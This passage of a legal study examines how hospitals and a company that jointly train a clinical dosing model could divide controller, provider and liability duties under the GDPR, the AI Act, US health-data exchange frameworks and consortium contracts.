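In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company ran a fan page on Facebook, and Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices. The company received only anonymous statistics about its visitors, but the EU Court of Justice held that it was a joint controller with Facebook because it had set up the page and chosen which audience the statistics should describe. The court said that a joint controller doesn't need access to the personal data, and that joint controllers need not be equally responsible, since they may be involved at different stages and to different degrees.

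In *Fashion ID* (2019), the EU Court of Justice decided responsibility separately for each stage of data processing. An online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its site, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they never clicked it. The court held that the shop was a joint controller for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards, because the shop had no say in that.

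The facts of C-683/21, decided in December 2023, are closer to those of the hospital network. Early in the pandemic, Lithuania's public health centre asked a company to develop a COVID-19 app. The app went online and 3,802 people entered their data, but the centre never found the money to buy it. Lithuania's data protection authority fined the centre EUR 12,000 and the company EUR 3,000. The centre argued that it had neither bought the app nor approved its release. The court held that a body which commissions an app and helps decide its purposes and means can still be a controller, unless it expressly objected to the release beforehand. Parties can be joint controllers without a formal agreement if their decisions complement each other and each decision has a tangible effect on the processing.

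Hospitals A, B and C might have doubts about the model but let the release go ahead because each separate question passed by majority vote. By the court's reasoning, a recorded doubt about the tests or the doctors' training would hardly count as an express objection to the release.

The company could not avoid responsibility just because it never saw a patient record. *IAB Europe* (2024) concerned an advertising association that wrote binding technical rules for recording internet users' consent and could exclude members that broke them. The court held that the association could be a joint controller with its members for those consent records, even without direct access to them. The association did not automatically share responsibility for what members later did with the data.

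### Federated learning under the GDPR

Applied to the hospital network, these cases suggest a different answer for each stage:

| Stage | Likely controller |
|---|---|
| Keeping notes for treatment | Each hospital for its own patients |
| Training on the notes and sending updates | The hospitals jointly, since they agreed on the purpose and method |
| Combining the updates | The same hospitals, if the updates are personal data |
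| Drafting a list for a patient | The hospital that treats the patient |

The company is a processor if it only carries out the hospitals' instructions, and a joint controller if it helps decide what the model is for or makes the main choices about the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, gives a similar example in its guidelines on controllers, in which several research institutes feed data they already hold into one institute's platform for a joint project. The institutes are joint controllers for the platform, and each is a separate controller for whatever it does elsewhere.

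Jacquemin lists the hospitals as controllers or joint controllers and the cloud provider as a processor, but the central aggregator could be any of the three. These roles depend on who has the authority to decide, which can't be determined from the technical design. Malpetti and colleagues' comparison of research methods gives a simpler account, in which the data controllers in federated learning remain responsible for legal compliance and security, and processors have related contractual duties. This account fits better when a network's members follow one hospital's plan than when five hospitals make the plan together.

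*Privacy-friendly evaluation of patient data with secure multiparty computation in a European pilot study* (2024) gives a small example of such a plan. Ballhausen and colleagues analysed the treatment of 48 patients who had received radiotherapy for tumours that had spread to the adrenal gland, half of them at a university hospital in Munich and half in Rome. The hospitals calculated joint results, such as a median survival of 19 months, without either one seeing the other's records. Under the Court of Justice's tests, two hospitals that agree on a question and a method are joint controllers of the study, and the cryptography does not change that. It does make a leak less likely, which reduces the chance that either hospital will have to pay for the other's mistake.

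In Sweden, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital planned to jointly train a model to predict which heart-failure patients would soon return to hospital, and they worked on the plan with the national data protection authority. A central legal question was whether sending a model to another care provider discloses patients' data.

The GDPR applies to combining updates only if the updates are personal data. Jacquemin reports that recent reviewers expect local models and updates will often remain personal data, but are much less sure about the final joint model. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice accepted that the same data, without names, may be personal data for a body that can link them back to people but not for a recipient that cannot reasonably do so. A masked update might therefore be personal data for hospital C but not for the company. Even then, the company could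 be a joint controller for the training inside the hospitals if it helped design that training, because joint control doesn't require access to the data.

Bürgler warns that anonymity is often temporary. Anyone who relies on it must consider future technology and new sources of data, and cannot ignore a method of re-identification just because it is illegal. Bürgler still thinks federated learning makes compliance easier. The hospitals share only what the training needs, and it is easier to trace where the data are and what they are used for, which helps in answering patients who ask. Federated learning also improves a hospital's chances of showing that training is compatible with the purpose for which it first collected the records.

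The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommended extra safeguards for federated learning in a 2025 briefing because updates can leak information about the training data. Regulators have disagreed about whether a finished model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model does not store any. The European Data Protection Board took a stricter view that December. Under its Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it, or of obtaining it through ordinary questions, is insignificant, and authorities have to assess this case by case.

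Under the same opinion, a body that deploys somebody else's model should make an appropriate check that it was trained lawfully. If the developer broke the law, an authority can order it to erase the data or, in a serious case, the model itself. So if hospital C had no right to use its notes for training, hospitals A, B, D and E could lose the tool too.

### Whether AI safety law should have joint providers

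Copying Article 26 of the GDPR is attractive because it would let several institutions legally divide the provider's duties. On one reading of the AI Act, all five hospitals are providers of the dosing tool, and each has the full set of duties with no legal way to divide them. Under a rule on joint providers, they could assign the testing and technical documentation to the company and leave each hospital to check its own records. A regulator could enforce that division without being bound by it.

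Such a rule would also cover a hospital that helped to plan the model and supplied records but never used the tool. That hospital probably has no provider duties now. The rule would also weaken the excuse that a participant could not see what the others were doing. If lacking access to the data is no defence for the owner of a fan page, it seems a poor defence for the five hospitals, which gave up that access themselves when they chose secure aggregation.

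But an order to correct a model can be more urgent than a patient's request to see a record. A hospital that receives a request for another hospital's file can forward it, and a two-week wait for the reply does little harm. If a model confuses milligrams and micrograms, somebody has to stop it the same day at all five hospitals. Article 26 of the GDPR makes the contact point optional. A rule for AI safety would need to make a contact point compulsory and give it the power to withdraw the model. The contact point would then look a lot like the single provider that the AI Act already assumes.

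Joint control is also hard to predict. Seven years after *Wirtschaftsakademie*, an administrative court in Cologne held that the German government's press office was not a joint controller with Facebook's owner, Meta, for the cookies on the office's fan page. If lawyers can still disagree about fan pages, five hospitals could hardly be sure which of them must arrange a safety assessment before the tool reaches a ward. A test based on the name on the product is crude, but the parties can apply it in advance.

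The *Wirtschaftsakademie* case also shows that an authority can choose which party to act against. The regulator in Schleswig-Holstein had ordered the education company, not Facebook, to take the page down, and in 2019 Germany's highest administrative court accepted that it could act against the company because that was quicker. Regulators of joint models would be tempted to do the same, because Hospital B is nearby and obeys orders, whereas the company might be abroad. B's small role should reduce any fine, but B would still have to defend itself over a model it could neither inspect nor repair.

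Copying Article 82 of the GDPR would add little for the patient, because everyone liable under the new product liability rules already owes compensation for the whole loss. Copying paragraph 3 as well might help participants more than patients, since a careful manufacturer could then escape liability.

A deeper mismatch is that the harm in the five-hospital case comes from how the stages combine, whereas Fashion ID's stages are easy to separate because sending data and using it are different acts. Perhaps C's bare numbers were clear to its own staff, the company averaged the updates correctly, and hospital E used the tool as instructed. If each party answers only for its own stage, nobody answers for whether the finished model is safe. Jacquemin makes a related criticism of data protection law itself, that harmful inferences and discrimination can arise even when the data are formally anonymous.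 Similarly, a shared model can draft a lethal dose without revealing anything about any patient.

It seems better to keep one provider for the finished model and borrow only part of the structure. Lawmakers could require participants to record who checks what, and bar them from using an agreement not to check as a defence. They could also copy the principle in Article 26(3), so that no private division of duties limits what a patient or a regulator can demand.

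### How US health-data exchanges bind their members

When a patient arrives at an American hospital, the hospital's software can request that patient's records from other hospitals across the country. Two frameworks make this possible: Carequality, which private organisations created, and the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), which Congress provided for in a 2016 law. *HHS Welcomes VA and Defense Health to TEFCA to Unify Care* (Pennic, 2026) reports that, with the arrival of the veterans' and military health systems in November 2026, TEFCA connects more than 110,000 clinical sites.

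No hospital could negotiate with that many partners, so the terms pass down a chain of contracts. In TEFCA, large networks sign the Common Agreement with a central coordinating body. These networks must get their own members to accept a standard set of terms, and those members must do the same with anyone who connects through them. A small clinic three contracts away from the central body has therefore accepted the same core duties as a national hospital chain. Carequality's contracts likewise bind both the companies that connect others to the framework, called implementers, and those companies' customers.

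Each framework has rules on permitted purposes, steps for settling disputes and a power to suspend members. In Carequality, members first try to settle a dispute informally. If that fails, the dispute goes to a panel and then to the steering committee.

All this depends heavily on checking members before they join. Once an organisation is in the directory, the others must respond automatically and immediately when it requests records to treat a patient. *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, the Health API Guy newsletter's summary of a 2026 complaint by the software maker Epic, quotes Epic's claim that a dishonest member who passes the entry checks has "near-unfettered" access to records from thousands of providers.

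### The dispute between Epic and Particle Health

The first major test came in March 2024, when Epic stopped answering some requests from customers of Particle Health, a start-up that connected companies to Carequality, and opened a dispute within the framework. Epic alleged that the customers claimed to be treating patients but wanted the records for other purposes. Carequality imposed a corrective action plan on Particle. In October it banned a former Particle client, Integritort, according to The HIPAA Journal's account of Epic's later complaint.

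Particle responded with an antitrust suit. It sells tools to health insurers, a market in which Epic competes, and it accused Epic of blocking record access for dozens of Particle's customers and pressing clients to leave (Agraz, *Federal Court Allows Particle Health's Antitrust Case Against Epic to Proceed*, 2025). In September 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed five of the nine claims, Healthcare Dive reported. The remaining claims included monopolisation and interference with a contract (Bloomberg Government, *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit*, 2025). An Epic spokesperson pointed out that the judge had also called the corrective action plan "entirely reasonable" (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*).

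The framework's own sanction fared rather well in court, while Epic's decision to act alone exposed it to years of litigation. Even if Epic was right about the misuse, it may also have had a commercial interest in cutting Particle off. The same suspicion would arise if hospital A, with 40% of the records, could exclude a smaller rival from the joint model by complaining about its data, so the power to suspend members is safer with a body that does not compete with them.

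### The suit against Health Gorilla

In January 2026 Epic, the technology provider OCHIN and three health systems sued Health Gorilla and several of its customers. Health Gorilla is another company that connects members to both frameworks. The complaint alleges that the customers took nearly 300,000 records under the pretence of treatment and marketed them to lawyers looking for clients. Health Gorilla denies wrongdoing and says it suspended the connections and began an investigation as soon as it learned of the allegations, according to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*.

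Some of the alleged misuse could be detected from the logs. RavillaMed, which offers care for chronic illness, allegedly took more than 17,000 records from Epic's users in August 2025 and 10,000 more in October, but sent far fewer back than a real clinic would. Other defendants allegedly hid their misuse by adding useless documents to patients' files. The complaint also describes people who started again under a new name after a ban. It alleges that Integritort's former chief executive co-founded Mammoth, which then obtained records through Health Gorilla. If this is true, suspending a company achieves little unless the framework also checks who is behind each new applicant.

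One defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, settled and admitted that its business had consisted of requesting and summarising records and passing them to law firms. A court order dated 20 March 2026 bars GuardDog from TEFCA and Carequality and requires it to delete the records, according to Open Minds' *GuardDog Telehealth Judgment & Permanent Injunction Bar Access To TEFCA, Carequality*. Yet GuardDog and Health Gorilla soon issued a joint statement in which GuardDog's co-owner maintained that its services had been for treatment. Health Gorilla cites 21 recorded meetings in which GuardDog had said so. Even if Health Gorilla was honest, the case is an argument against relying on what members declare about themselves.

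A log can show whose account made a request without showing who was using the account. Epic had accused another defendant, SelfRx, of retrieving over 100,000 records. Epic dropped its claims in June, and SelfRx said it didn't know who had taken the records, as Olsen (2026) reports in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*.

The remaining defendants argue that Epic should not be in court at all. Under the Carequality contract, as quoted in a later article on *Epic v. Health Gorilla* (Keeler, 2026), a member can skip the dispute process only if it believes another member will cause irreparable harm and it seeks an immediate court order to prevent that harm. It must also tell Carequality within two business days. Health Gorilla and RavillaMed argue that Epic never asked for such an order. Keeler finds this argument strong and Epic's possible replies somewhat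 strained. Health Gorilla also argues that the agreements give Epic and the hospitals no contract rights they can enforce against it. If so, members bound by identical terms could not necessarily sue each other for breaking them.

The defendants repeated the point about the dispute process in April, according to MLex's *Health Gorilla, others push for dismissal of US case over health records* (2026). The Sequoia Project, the nonprofit that the US government chose in 2019 to coordinate TEFCA, lists the suit as pending in its case summary, *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*, and mentions no ruling on the requests to dismiss it.

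Patients had no part in any of these contracts, but nine class actions were filed on their behalf. In August 2026 a panel of federal judges sent all nine to one court in Florida (Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, *Transfer Order*, 2026). Every case names Health Gorilla, and some also name Epic or the hospitals whose records the customers requested, accusing them of failing to protect those records. Epic and two of its fellow plaintiffs in its own suit, Trinity Health and Reid Health, are therefore also defendants in patients' suits. Two of the patients opposed combining the cases because each kind of defendant had a different role and its liability would depend on different evidence. The panel replied that Health Gorilla's conduct was central to all the cases. It also intended to add Epic's suit.

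An EU patient could have used Article 26(3) to demand answers from any joint controller. The American patients have to rely mainly on claims of negligence and on the theory that whoever held their records had implicitly promised to protect them. The exchange agreements assign duties among members in great detail, but patients have to work out for themselves whom to sue.

The frameworks have grown regardless, and the government has responded with closer supervision. In June the federal health-technology office announced more oversight of TEFCA and awarded a new contract to oversee its rules, according to *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts* (Olsen, 2026).

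### Access committees for research data

Research databases check the purpose of each request before anyone sees the data, which would take too long in emergency care. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs several databases of genetic data from many institutions, the best known of which is dbGaP. A researcher has to describe the project, and a data access committee checks that it fits what the patients consented to. An official of the researcher's institution also signs the application, so the institution can't later claim that the researcher alone was responsible for a violation. Users must report a security incident within 24 hours, and NIH can withdraw access if they break the terms.

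The EU is building a similar system for health records in general. The European Health Data Space will open records to approved research from 2029. National bodies will issue permits and can bar a user for up to five years for breaking the rules. Jacquemin notes that the project is testing a federated design, so some of these permits may one day cover joint training.

Committees and permits control what a user takes out. Hospital C would easily have passed such a check because it had a legitimate purpose and honest staff. A joint training network also needs somebody to examine what each member contributes.

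### What carries over to joint training

Identical terms for all members would transfer well. If every hospital in a network accepts the same duty to check units and report errors, hospital E doesn't need a separate agreement with C, and a sixth hospital can join without reopening the other five contracts. The Health Gorilla case suggests settling beforehand whether members can enforce those terms against each other. It also shows the value of an unambiguous emergency exception. A network should be able to stop using a model before resolving a dispute about the cause, since a process that takes seven months can't help a child who needs a dose tonight.

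Entry checks carry over only in part. A clinic that takes 27,000 records and returns hardly any looks suspicious, but an honest mistake in a hospital's notes gives no such sign, so somebody has to run a test to find it. Asking hospital C whether its records were accurate would have been as uninformative as Health Gorilla's 21 meetings, though for a more innocent reason, since C believed they were.

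The comparison fails when a member is suspended. A member expelled from a data-sharing framework can take no more records, and a court can order it to delete those it has. Copies may survive with a law firm, but they are still separate files that somebody can find and destroy. If the network suspends hospital C, C's influence may stay in the model until the others retrain it. The people at risk also differ, because misuse of records harms the patients they describe, while C's error harmed a patient of another hospital, which still has the model after C has gone.

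In 2025, NIH told users of its restricted genetic data that they may not share generative AI models trained on the data, or keep them after the project ends, because the models might leak that data. This rule treats a model like a copy of the records, which works when one research team has trained one model for one project. In a hospital network, the same rule would require all five hospitals to delete the tool whenever one of them lost the right to its data.

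## Dividing duties by contract and by legal form

Under existing law, the five hospitals and the company can divide much of the work and cost by agreement. That agreement determines what each member must do and who reimburses whom after an injury. The network's legal form determines who signs its contracts and whom an outsider can easily sue.

### Four legal forms

| | Lead hospital | Outside company | Jointly owned entity | Contract only |
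|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs with suppliers | Hospital A | The company | The entity | Each member, or one that the others authorise |
| Whom a patient can most easily sue, besides the treating hospital | A | The company | The entity | Any member that the patient can show was at fault |
| Assets and insurance | A's own | The company's | Whatever the owners put in, plus any policy the entity buys | Each member's own |
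| Who can order a fix | A | The company | The entity's managers | The members by vote, unless the contract gives one of them the power |
| When a member leaves | Its contract with A ends, but if A itself leaves, a successor needs new licences and contracts | Its contract ends and the company keeps the model | It gives up its share and the entity keeps the model | The others carry on, and the contract decides who may use the model |

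A lead hospital is the quickest form to set up, because the hospital already has staff, insurance and a legal department. The Cancer AI Alliance, with Fred Hutch as its coordinating centre, comes close to this form. In the five-hospital network, hospital A would license the base model, hire the company as a subcontractor and sign the same agreement with B, C, D and E. If hospital A released the tool under its own name, it would probably also become the tool's provider and manufacturer, even though the tool was trained partly on records it cannot see. Hospital A could reasonably ask the other four to pay for that risk.

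An outside company can take on the risk as part of its business, roughly as Epic does in running Cosmos. If the company goes bankrupt, though, its administrator may sell the model or switch off the servers. The hospitals can protect themselves by having the company deposit the parameters, training code and log with an independent custodian, who gives them to the hospitals if the company fails. The base-model licence has to allow that transfer.

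Hospitals that want a permanent body under their own control can found one. Truveta, a company that a group of US health systems set up in 2020, pools their records and has trained a language model to put clinical notes into a standard form. Such an entity can hold licences, employ engineers and act as the manufacturer under device law, which a network that exists only as a contract cannot do. But the owners of a limited company can normally lose only what they put in. A GmbH, a German limited company, needs EUR 25,000 of capital, less than 3% of the injured child's EUR 900,000 loss in the earlier example. The hospitals might still be liable themselves, for instance because they had the tool developed. In a European Economic Interest Grouping, an EU legal form for cooperation across borders, every member is liable without limit for the grouping's debts. This is much safer for patients, but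 few hospital boards would accept unlimited liability.

EU research projects usually rely on a contract alone. Malpetti and colleagues describe one such project, MELLODDY, in which ten pharmaceutical companies jointly trained models for drug discovery. A typical consortium clause, reproduced in Law Insider's *Attachments inconsistencies and severability*, rules out any "joint venture, agency, partnership" among the members and normally stops any member from making binding declarations on behalf of the others.

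Such a clause may not determine the members' liability to outsiders. German law, for example, can treat parties that pursue a common purpose as a partnership, and if the partnership deals with others in its own name, its members are personally liable for its debts. A network that disclaimed any partnership but put its own name on the tool might therefore still expose its members to personal liability.

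For the dosing tool, a well-insured company with a deposit arrangement seems the best of the four. A jointly owned entity would suit a network whose members expect it to last and grow, provided the owners give it enough money. A contract alone is enough for a study that ends before anyone uses the model on patients, but a tool on hospital wards needs somebody who can withdraw it the same day.

### What members promise about data and updates

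The members need an agreement whatever legal form they choose. Ellrott and colleagues recommend a written Federation Agreement that assigns roles under data protection law, sets levels of access to code and models, and gives a committee deadlines for deciding on requests. It should also cover how patients and institutions can withdraw, how to report incidents, and when to return to an earlier version or remove a member's influence. Their outline does not cover who pays for an injury.

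For that, the hospitals could look at DESCA, a template for consortia in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. BayFOR's *DESCA 2.1 released* (2026), an announcement by a Bavarian research-funding adviser, calls it the de facto standard. The March 2026 version adds a subsection on claims against "auxiliary persons", which would include a member's employees and subcontractors. The previous version, DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024), is written mainly for partners who exchange research results and then use them separately, so several of its clauses are a poor fit for a tool that everyone builds and uses together.

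Under its terms on data quality, for example, each member must take "reasonable measures to ensure the accuracy" of what it supplies, but does not warrant that the material is fit for any purpose. The recipient is "entirely and solely liable" for how it uses the material. Hospital C could argue that its updates came with no promise about children's doses. The others could reply that comparing recorded doses with published ranges is a reasonable measure, and that C did not take it.

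In a better clause, C would promise to check its records with an agreed program before every round and to report the result truthfully. C should not promise that its records contain no errors, because no hospital could keep that promise.

The agreement must also define permitted use. If it allows the tool only for adults until the company has tested children's doses, hospital E breaks the agreement by using it on a child, and C has good grounds to refuse when E asks for reimbursement. The same clause should settle who may sell access to the model and whether a hospital may tune its own copy, since tuning can make the hospital a new provider. Malpetti and colleagues report that people typically regard a jointly trained model as the members' joint intellectual property, in which a data processor has no automatic share. The hospitals may therefore need to license their own model to the company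 before it can release the tool.

Software contracts usually let the customer test a delivery and then accept or reject it. With secure aggregation, the company cannot test a single hospital's update, so acceptance has to apply to the combined model. The agreement should add that accepting the model does not excuse C for an error that the tests could not reveal. Ellrott and colleagues suggest fixing and recording the versions of the data and the model before each training cycle, which would at least let the members establish later which records C used. They also suggest stopping aggregation whenever the gap in performance between hospitals or groups of patients exceeds a preset limit.

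### Release, audit and incidents

To avoid the voting puzzle described earlier, the members should vote on the release, not separately on data, tests and training. A simple majority is enough if each hospital may refuse the tool for its own wards. If one hospital reports a serious error, the company should suspend the tool everywhere, without waiting for a vote, until it has investigated. An overcautious hospital might raise false alarms, but doctors would then only have to write the lists themselves for a few days.

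DESCA's procedure for breaches is far slower. A member that breaks the agreement gets 30 days to fix the breach. If the breach is substantial and the member has not fixed it, or cannot, the general assembly may declare the member in default and end its participation. This works well for late reports, but it would leave a model that recommends a wrong dose in use on the wards for a month.

Audits under the contract must not reveal one hospital's records to another. Schnurr (2026) suggests in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a supplier could show sensitive material to a trusted third party, which would verify it and keep it confidential. An auditor could visit hospital C, run the unit check on C's dated records, and tell the company only whether the result matched what C had reported.

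DESCA requires members to give prompt notice of any problem likely to affect the project. A fixed limit, such as 24 hours, would be better for the dosing tool, because the manufacturer has its own deadline for reporting injuries to the authorities. The duty should also cover mistakes that have not yet hurt anyone. If C finds the mixed-up units in a routine check, the other hospitals need to know that day. C may hesitate if a report could expose it to a large claim, so the agreement could reduce a hospital's share of the cost when it reports its own error early.

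### Limits on what members owe each other

Under DESCA, a member owes the others no compensation for indirect losses such as lost revenue, unless it breached confidentiality. Its total liability to them is limited to its share of the project's costs, or twice that share if they choose the higher limit. Neither limit applies to deliberate acts or gross negligence.

Suppose the hospitals' project costs EUR 2 million and C's share is 10%. C's limit would be EUR 200,000 or EUR 400,000. In the earlier example, C's part of the child's loss was EUR 270,000, so under the lower limit whoever had paid the parents would bear the remaining EUR 70,000. A limit based on project costs makes sense when the worst outcome is a lost grant, but one injury from a clinical tool can cost more than C's whole contribution to the project.

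The cap might not apply anyway, because according to DESCA's notes it covers only contractual liability. If the company pays the parents under the product liability rules, its right to recover C's share comes from legislation, so it might claim the full EUR 270,000 unless the agreement also limits that right.

DESCA's clause on injuries to outsiders is even harder to apply. It makes each member "solely liable" for damage that results from performing its obligations or from using the project's results. The child's injury resulted from both, since C trained the model as agreed and E used the result. Two hospitals can't each be solely liable for the same injury. A court might favour C, because the clause on supplied material puts the risk of use on the recipient, but then C would pay nothing even though its records were faulty.

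An agreement for a shared model should directly set each party's share of a loss. For instance, the hospital whose records contained the error could pay a fixed part, and all five could split any loss that nobody can trace, perhaps in proportion to their training weights. These weights are a poor guide to who caused an error, but they are a tolerable way to share an untraceable loss if everyone has agreed to them in advance.

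### Leaving the network

When a hospital leaves, DESCA keeps the clauses on confidentiality, access rights, liability and disputes in force, and the hospital must still hand over everything due for the period in which it took part.

A hospital's influence on a joint model may also remain after it leaves. If C leaves, later versions may still contain its error and injure patients, though C can no longer test or stop those versions. It seems fair to end C's duty to reimburse the others once they have had a reasonable time to retrain without it. In return, C should keep dated copies of its training records. People can bring claims under the EU's product liability rules for up to ten years after a product's release, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear, so deleting the records after a year could make it impossible to prove C's share. Privacy law limits how long C can keep full notes, but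 a dated extract of drugs, doses and units might be enough.

The other institutions will want the right to keep using the current model while they retrain. C can grant this right if it is leaving because of cost or a change of strategy. If C has lost the legal right to use its patients' records for training, its consent isn't enough.

### The compulsory agreement with suppliers

Some of these terms will become mandatory in August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk duties start to apply to medical devices. Article 25(4) will then require the provider to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and help they will give it. The article does not require terms on compensation, indemnities or insurance.

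It is unclear whether hospital C is one of these suppliers, because the text that the European Commission publishes does not list data among the inputs. Schnurr nevertheless counts fine-tuning datasets among the inputs to a high-risk system. This suits the article's purpose, because a provider responsible for the quality of training data needs help from whoever holds the data. C also runs the training on its own machines and sends back the result, which looks like a service even if the update is not a component.

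C must also be a "third party", which it is if the company is the provider. If the network is the provider, C is arguably part of it and so not a third party. If each hospital is the provider of its own copy, each needs an agreement with the other four and with the company. That makes 15 two-party agreements, compared with five if the company is the only provider, although a single document signed by everyone can cover them all.

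Schnurr argues that suppliers within the article's scope cannot waive the duty, but that the provider may ask only for what it needs to meet a specific obligation. The more an input affects the system's risks, the more the provider may ask. The company could therefore question C closely about how it records children's doses, but not about its finances.

Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, although the wording of Article 25(4) contains no such limit. More distant suppliers would pass information along the chain of contracts. If the company obtained the base model through a cloud service, it would ask the cloud service, which would ask the developer. This is practical because a developer may not know where its model ends up. It also suits large technology suppliers, some of which gave support or input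 to the series in which the paper appears.

The Act allows the Commission's AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements, but the office does not appear to have published any by early December 2026. A public hospital that hires the company could start from the European Commission's working document *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). SCL's privately drafted *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) has a clause on third-party suppliers to providers and lists events that suspend or end the contract. The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* covers the data itself. The hospitals would have to adapt any of these, because each hospital is both a supplier and a customer.

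### What base-model suppliers accept

Suppliers of open models usually accept little responsibility for what others build with them. Meta's licence for Llama 2, the model behind the English Foresight project, provides it "as is" and requires users to indemnify Meta against third parties' claims over their use of it. If the five hospitals had started from Llama 2 and the parents sued Meta, Meta could try to recover the cost from the hospitals.

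The FLAIMME cancer centres are tuning MedGemma, a medical model from Google. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* require users to seek authorisation from the health regulator where the law requires it, so the regulatory work falls on whoever turns the model into a clinical tool. Anyone who passes on a modified version must mark the changed files and give each recipient a copy of the terms. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover many of its general models, also bind anyone who uses a derivative. Under terms like these, hospital E would owe duties to the supplier even if the company had done all the training.

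Some suppliers instead offer hosted tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the supplier trains the model on its own machines. In its *Service terms*, OpenAI promises to indemnify business customers if a third party claims that the model's output infringes its intellectual property. The promise does not apply if the customer had no right to use its fine-tuning files, or if the customer modified the output or combined it with other companies' products. A patient's claim over a wrong dose is not about intellectual property, so this indemnity would not help hospital E.

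Suppliers may soon ask for more. Orrick advises them to make customers report any fine-tuning, allow audits, pay the cost of updating regulatory documents, and cover any fines the supplier incurs because of the customer's breach. The hospitals should read such terms carefully, because they could not let a supplier inspect patients' records, and with masked updates the company could not tell the supplier what each hospital had changed. Orrick also warns that extra restrictions may make an open model lose its exemption under the AI Act, although the Commission accepts reasonable limits on dangerous uses.

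Article 25(4) may conflict with these licences. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A standard licence that offers the model "as is" hardly specifies the help that the provider of a high-risk system needs. Schnurr would let a supplier avoid the duty to specify this help by clearly ruling out high-risk uses, but not if it markets its product for them or has knowingly accepted them under an existing contract. A supplier that publishes a medical model and tells users to seek a health regulator's approval would find it hard to argue that it never expected clinical use.

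### Insurance

The hospitals' existing insurance may not cover all this. Hospital E's medical malpractice policy probably covers a doctor who carelessly accepts a draft, but it may not cover E as a maker of software. C's policy covers harm from C's treatment of patients, and the child was never C's patient, so C could be uninsured for the risk it brings to the network.

Insurers have also begun to treat AI separately. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wordings many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The US insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover, which applies to any use of AI. Since these exclusions are optional, two hospitals with apparently similar policies may have quite different cover.

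Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched cover for losses from AI errors. Armilla said at the launch that the policy pays when a model performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. That would help if the dosing tool deteriorated over several months of training, but it might not help with C's mixed-up units if the model had made that mistake from the start.

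A clause that only requires "adequate insurance" would not address most of these problems. The agreement should set a minimum sum and require written confirmation that the policy covers the joint model, including claims by other hospitals' patients. Many liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, so a hospital that leaves should also have to keep its cover for some years afterwards.

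### Hospital C's promise to hospital E

Suppose C signs an indemnity, promising to reimburse E for any loss that errors in C's records cause. This improves E's position, because E would have to prove the error and its effect but not that C was careless. E has now paid the parents the full EUR 900,000, including C's EUR 270,000. How much of C's part E can recover depends on C's finances and on the cap:

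| C's position | E recovers (EUR) | E still bears (EUR) |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent, no cap | 270,000 | 0 |
| Solvent, with a cap of EUR 200,000 | 200,000 | 70,000 |
| Insolvent, with creditors receiving 10% | 27,000 | 243,000 |
| Insolvent, but an insurer covers the whole claim | 270,000 | 0 |

A small hospital might make this promise in good faith and then be unable to keep it after one serious injury. E should therefore ask for proof of insurance, and check that C's policy covers promises made in contracts, because many policies exclude liability that exists only under a contract. The members could also create a common fund. If each paid in EUR 60,000, the fund would hold EUR 300,000, enough for C's part of this loss but not for a second one of the same size. A public hospital is less likely to go bankrupt, but it may not be allowed to make the promise. In Texas, for example, the state constitution's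 limits on public debt generally prevent state institutions from giving an unlimited indemnity.

The parents never signed the promise, so even if it is fully insured, they can still claim from E or the company. Neither can use a contract to exclude its product liability to the child. E has to pay first and then pursue C for the money, which may take years.

The promise also doesn't bind a regulator. If an authority orders E to stop using the tool, E must stop even though C has agreed to bear the cost. C's promise might cover the cost of replacing the tool, but courts in some countries would refuse to enforce a promise to pay E's fines, because E would have little reason to change what it does if somebody else paid them.

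## Assigning and enforcing safety duties

An indemnity pays out only after an injury, so somebody also has to prevent injuries by checking the records, testing the model and taking it off the wards if it fails. The AI Act already assigns some of this work, though not always to an institution that can do it.

### Who can see a problem and who can stop it

Suppose the company releases the dosing tool under its own name, which makes it the provider and the five hospitals deployers. The main duties then look like this:

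| Duty | Who can see the problem | Who can stop it cheaply | Whom the AI Act names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Each hospital, in its own records | The same hospital | The company |
| Tests before release | The company, in the combined model's drafts | The company | The company |
| Release decision | The company, from the test results | The company | The company |
| Local validation | Each hospital, on its own patients | The same hospital | Nobody directly |
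| Monitoring | Each hospital on its wards, the company across all five | Both | Both |
| Incident reports | The hospital that treats the injured patient | The same hospital | The hospital tells the company, which tells the authority |
| Suspension and rollback | Whoever learns of the error first | Each hospital on its own wards, the company everywhere | Both |
| Record keeping | The company for versions and tests, each hospital for its records and its use of the tool | Both | The company for documentation, each hospital for logs of use |

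The mismatch between who is accountable and who can act is worst for data checks. The company is accountable for records it cannot read, while hospital C could search its own records for one drug in an afternoon.

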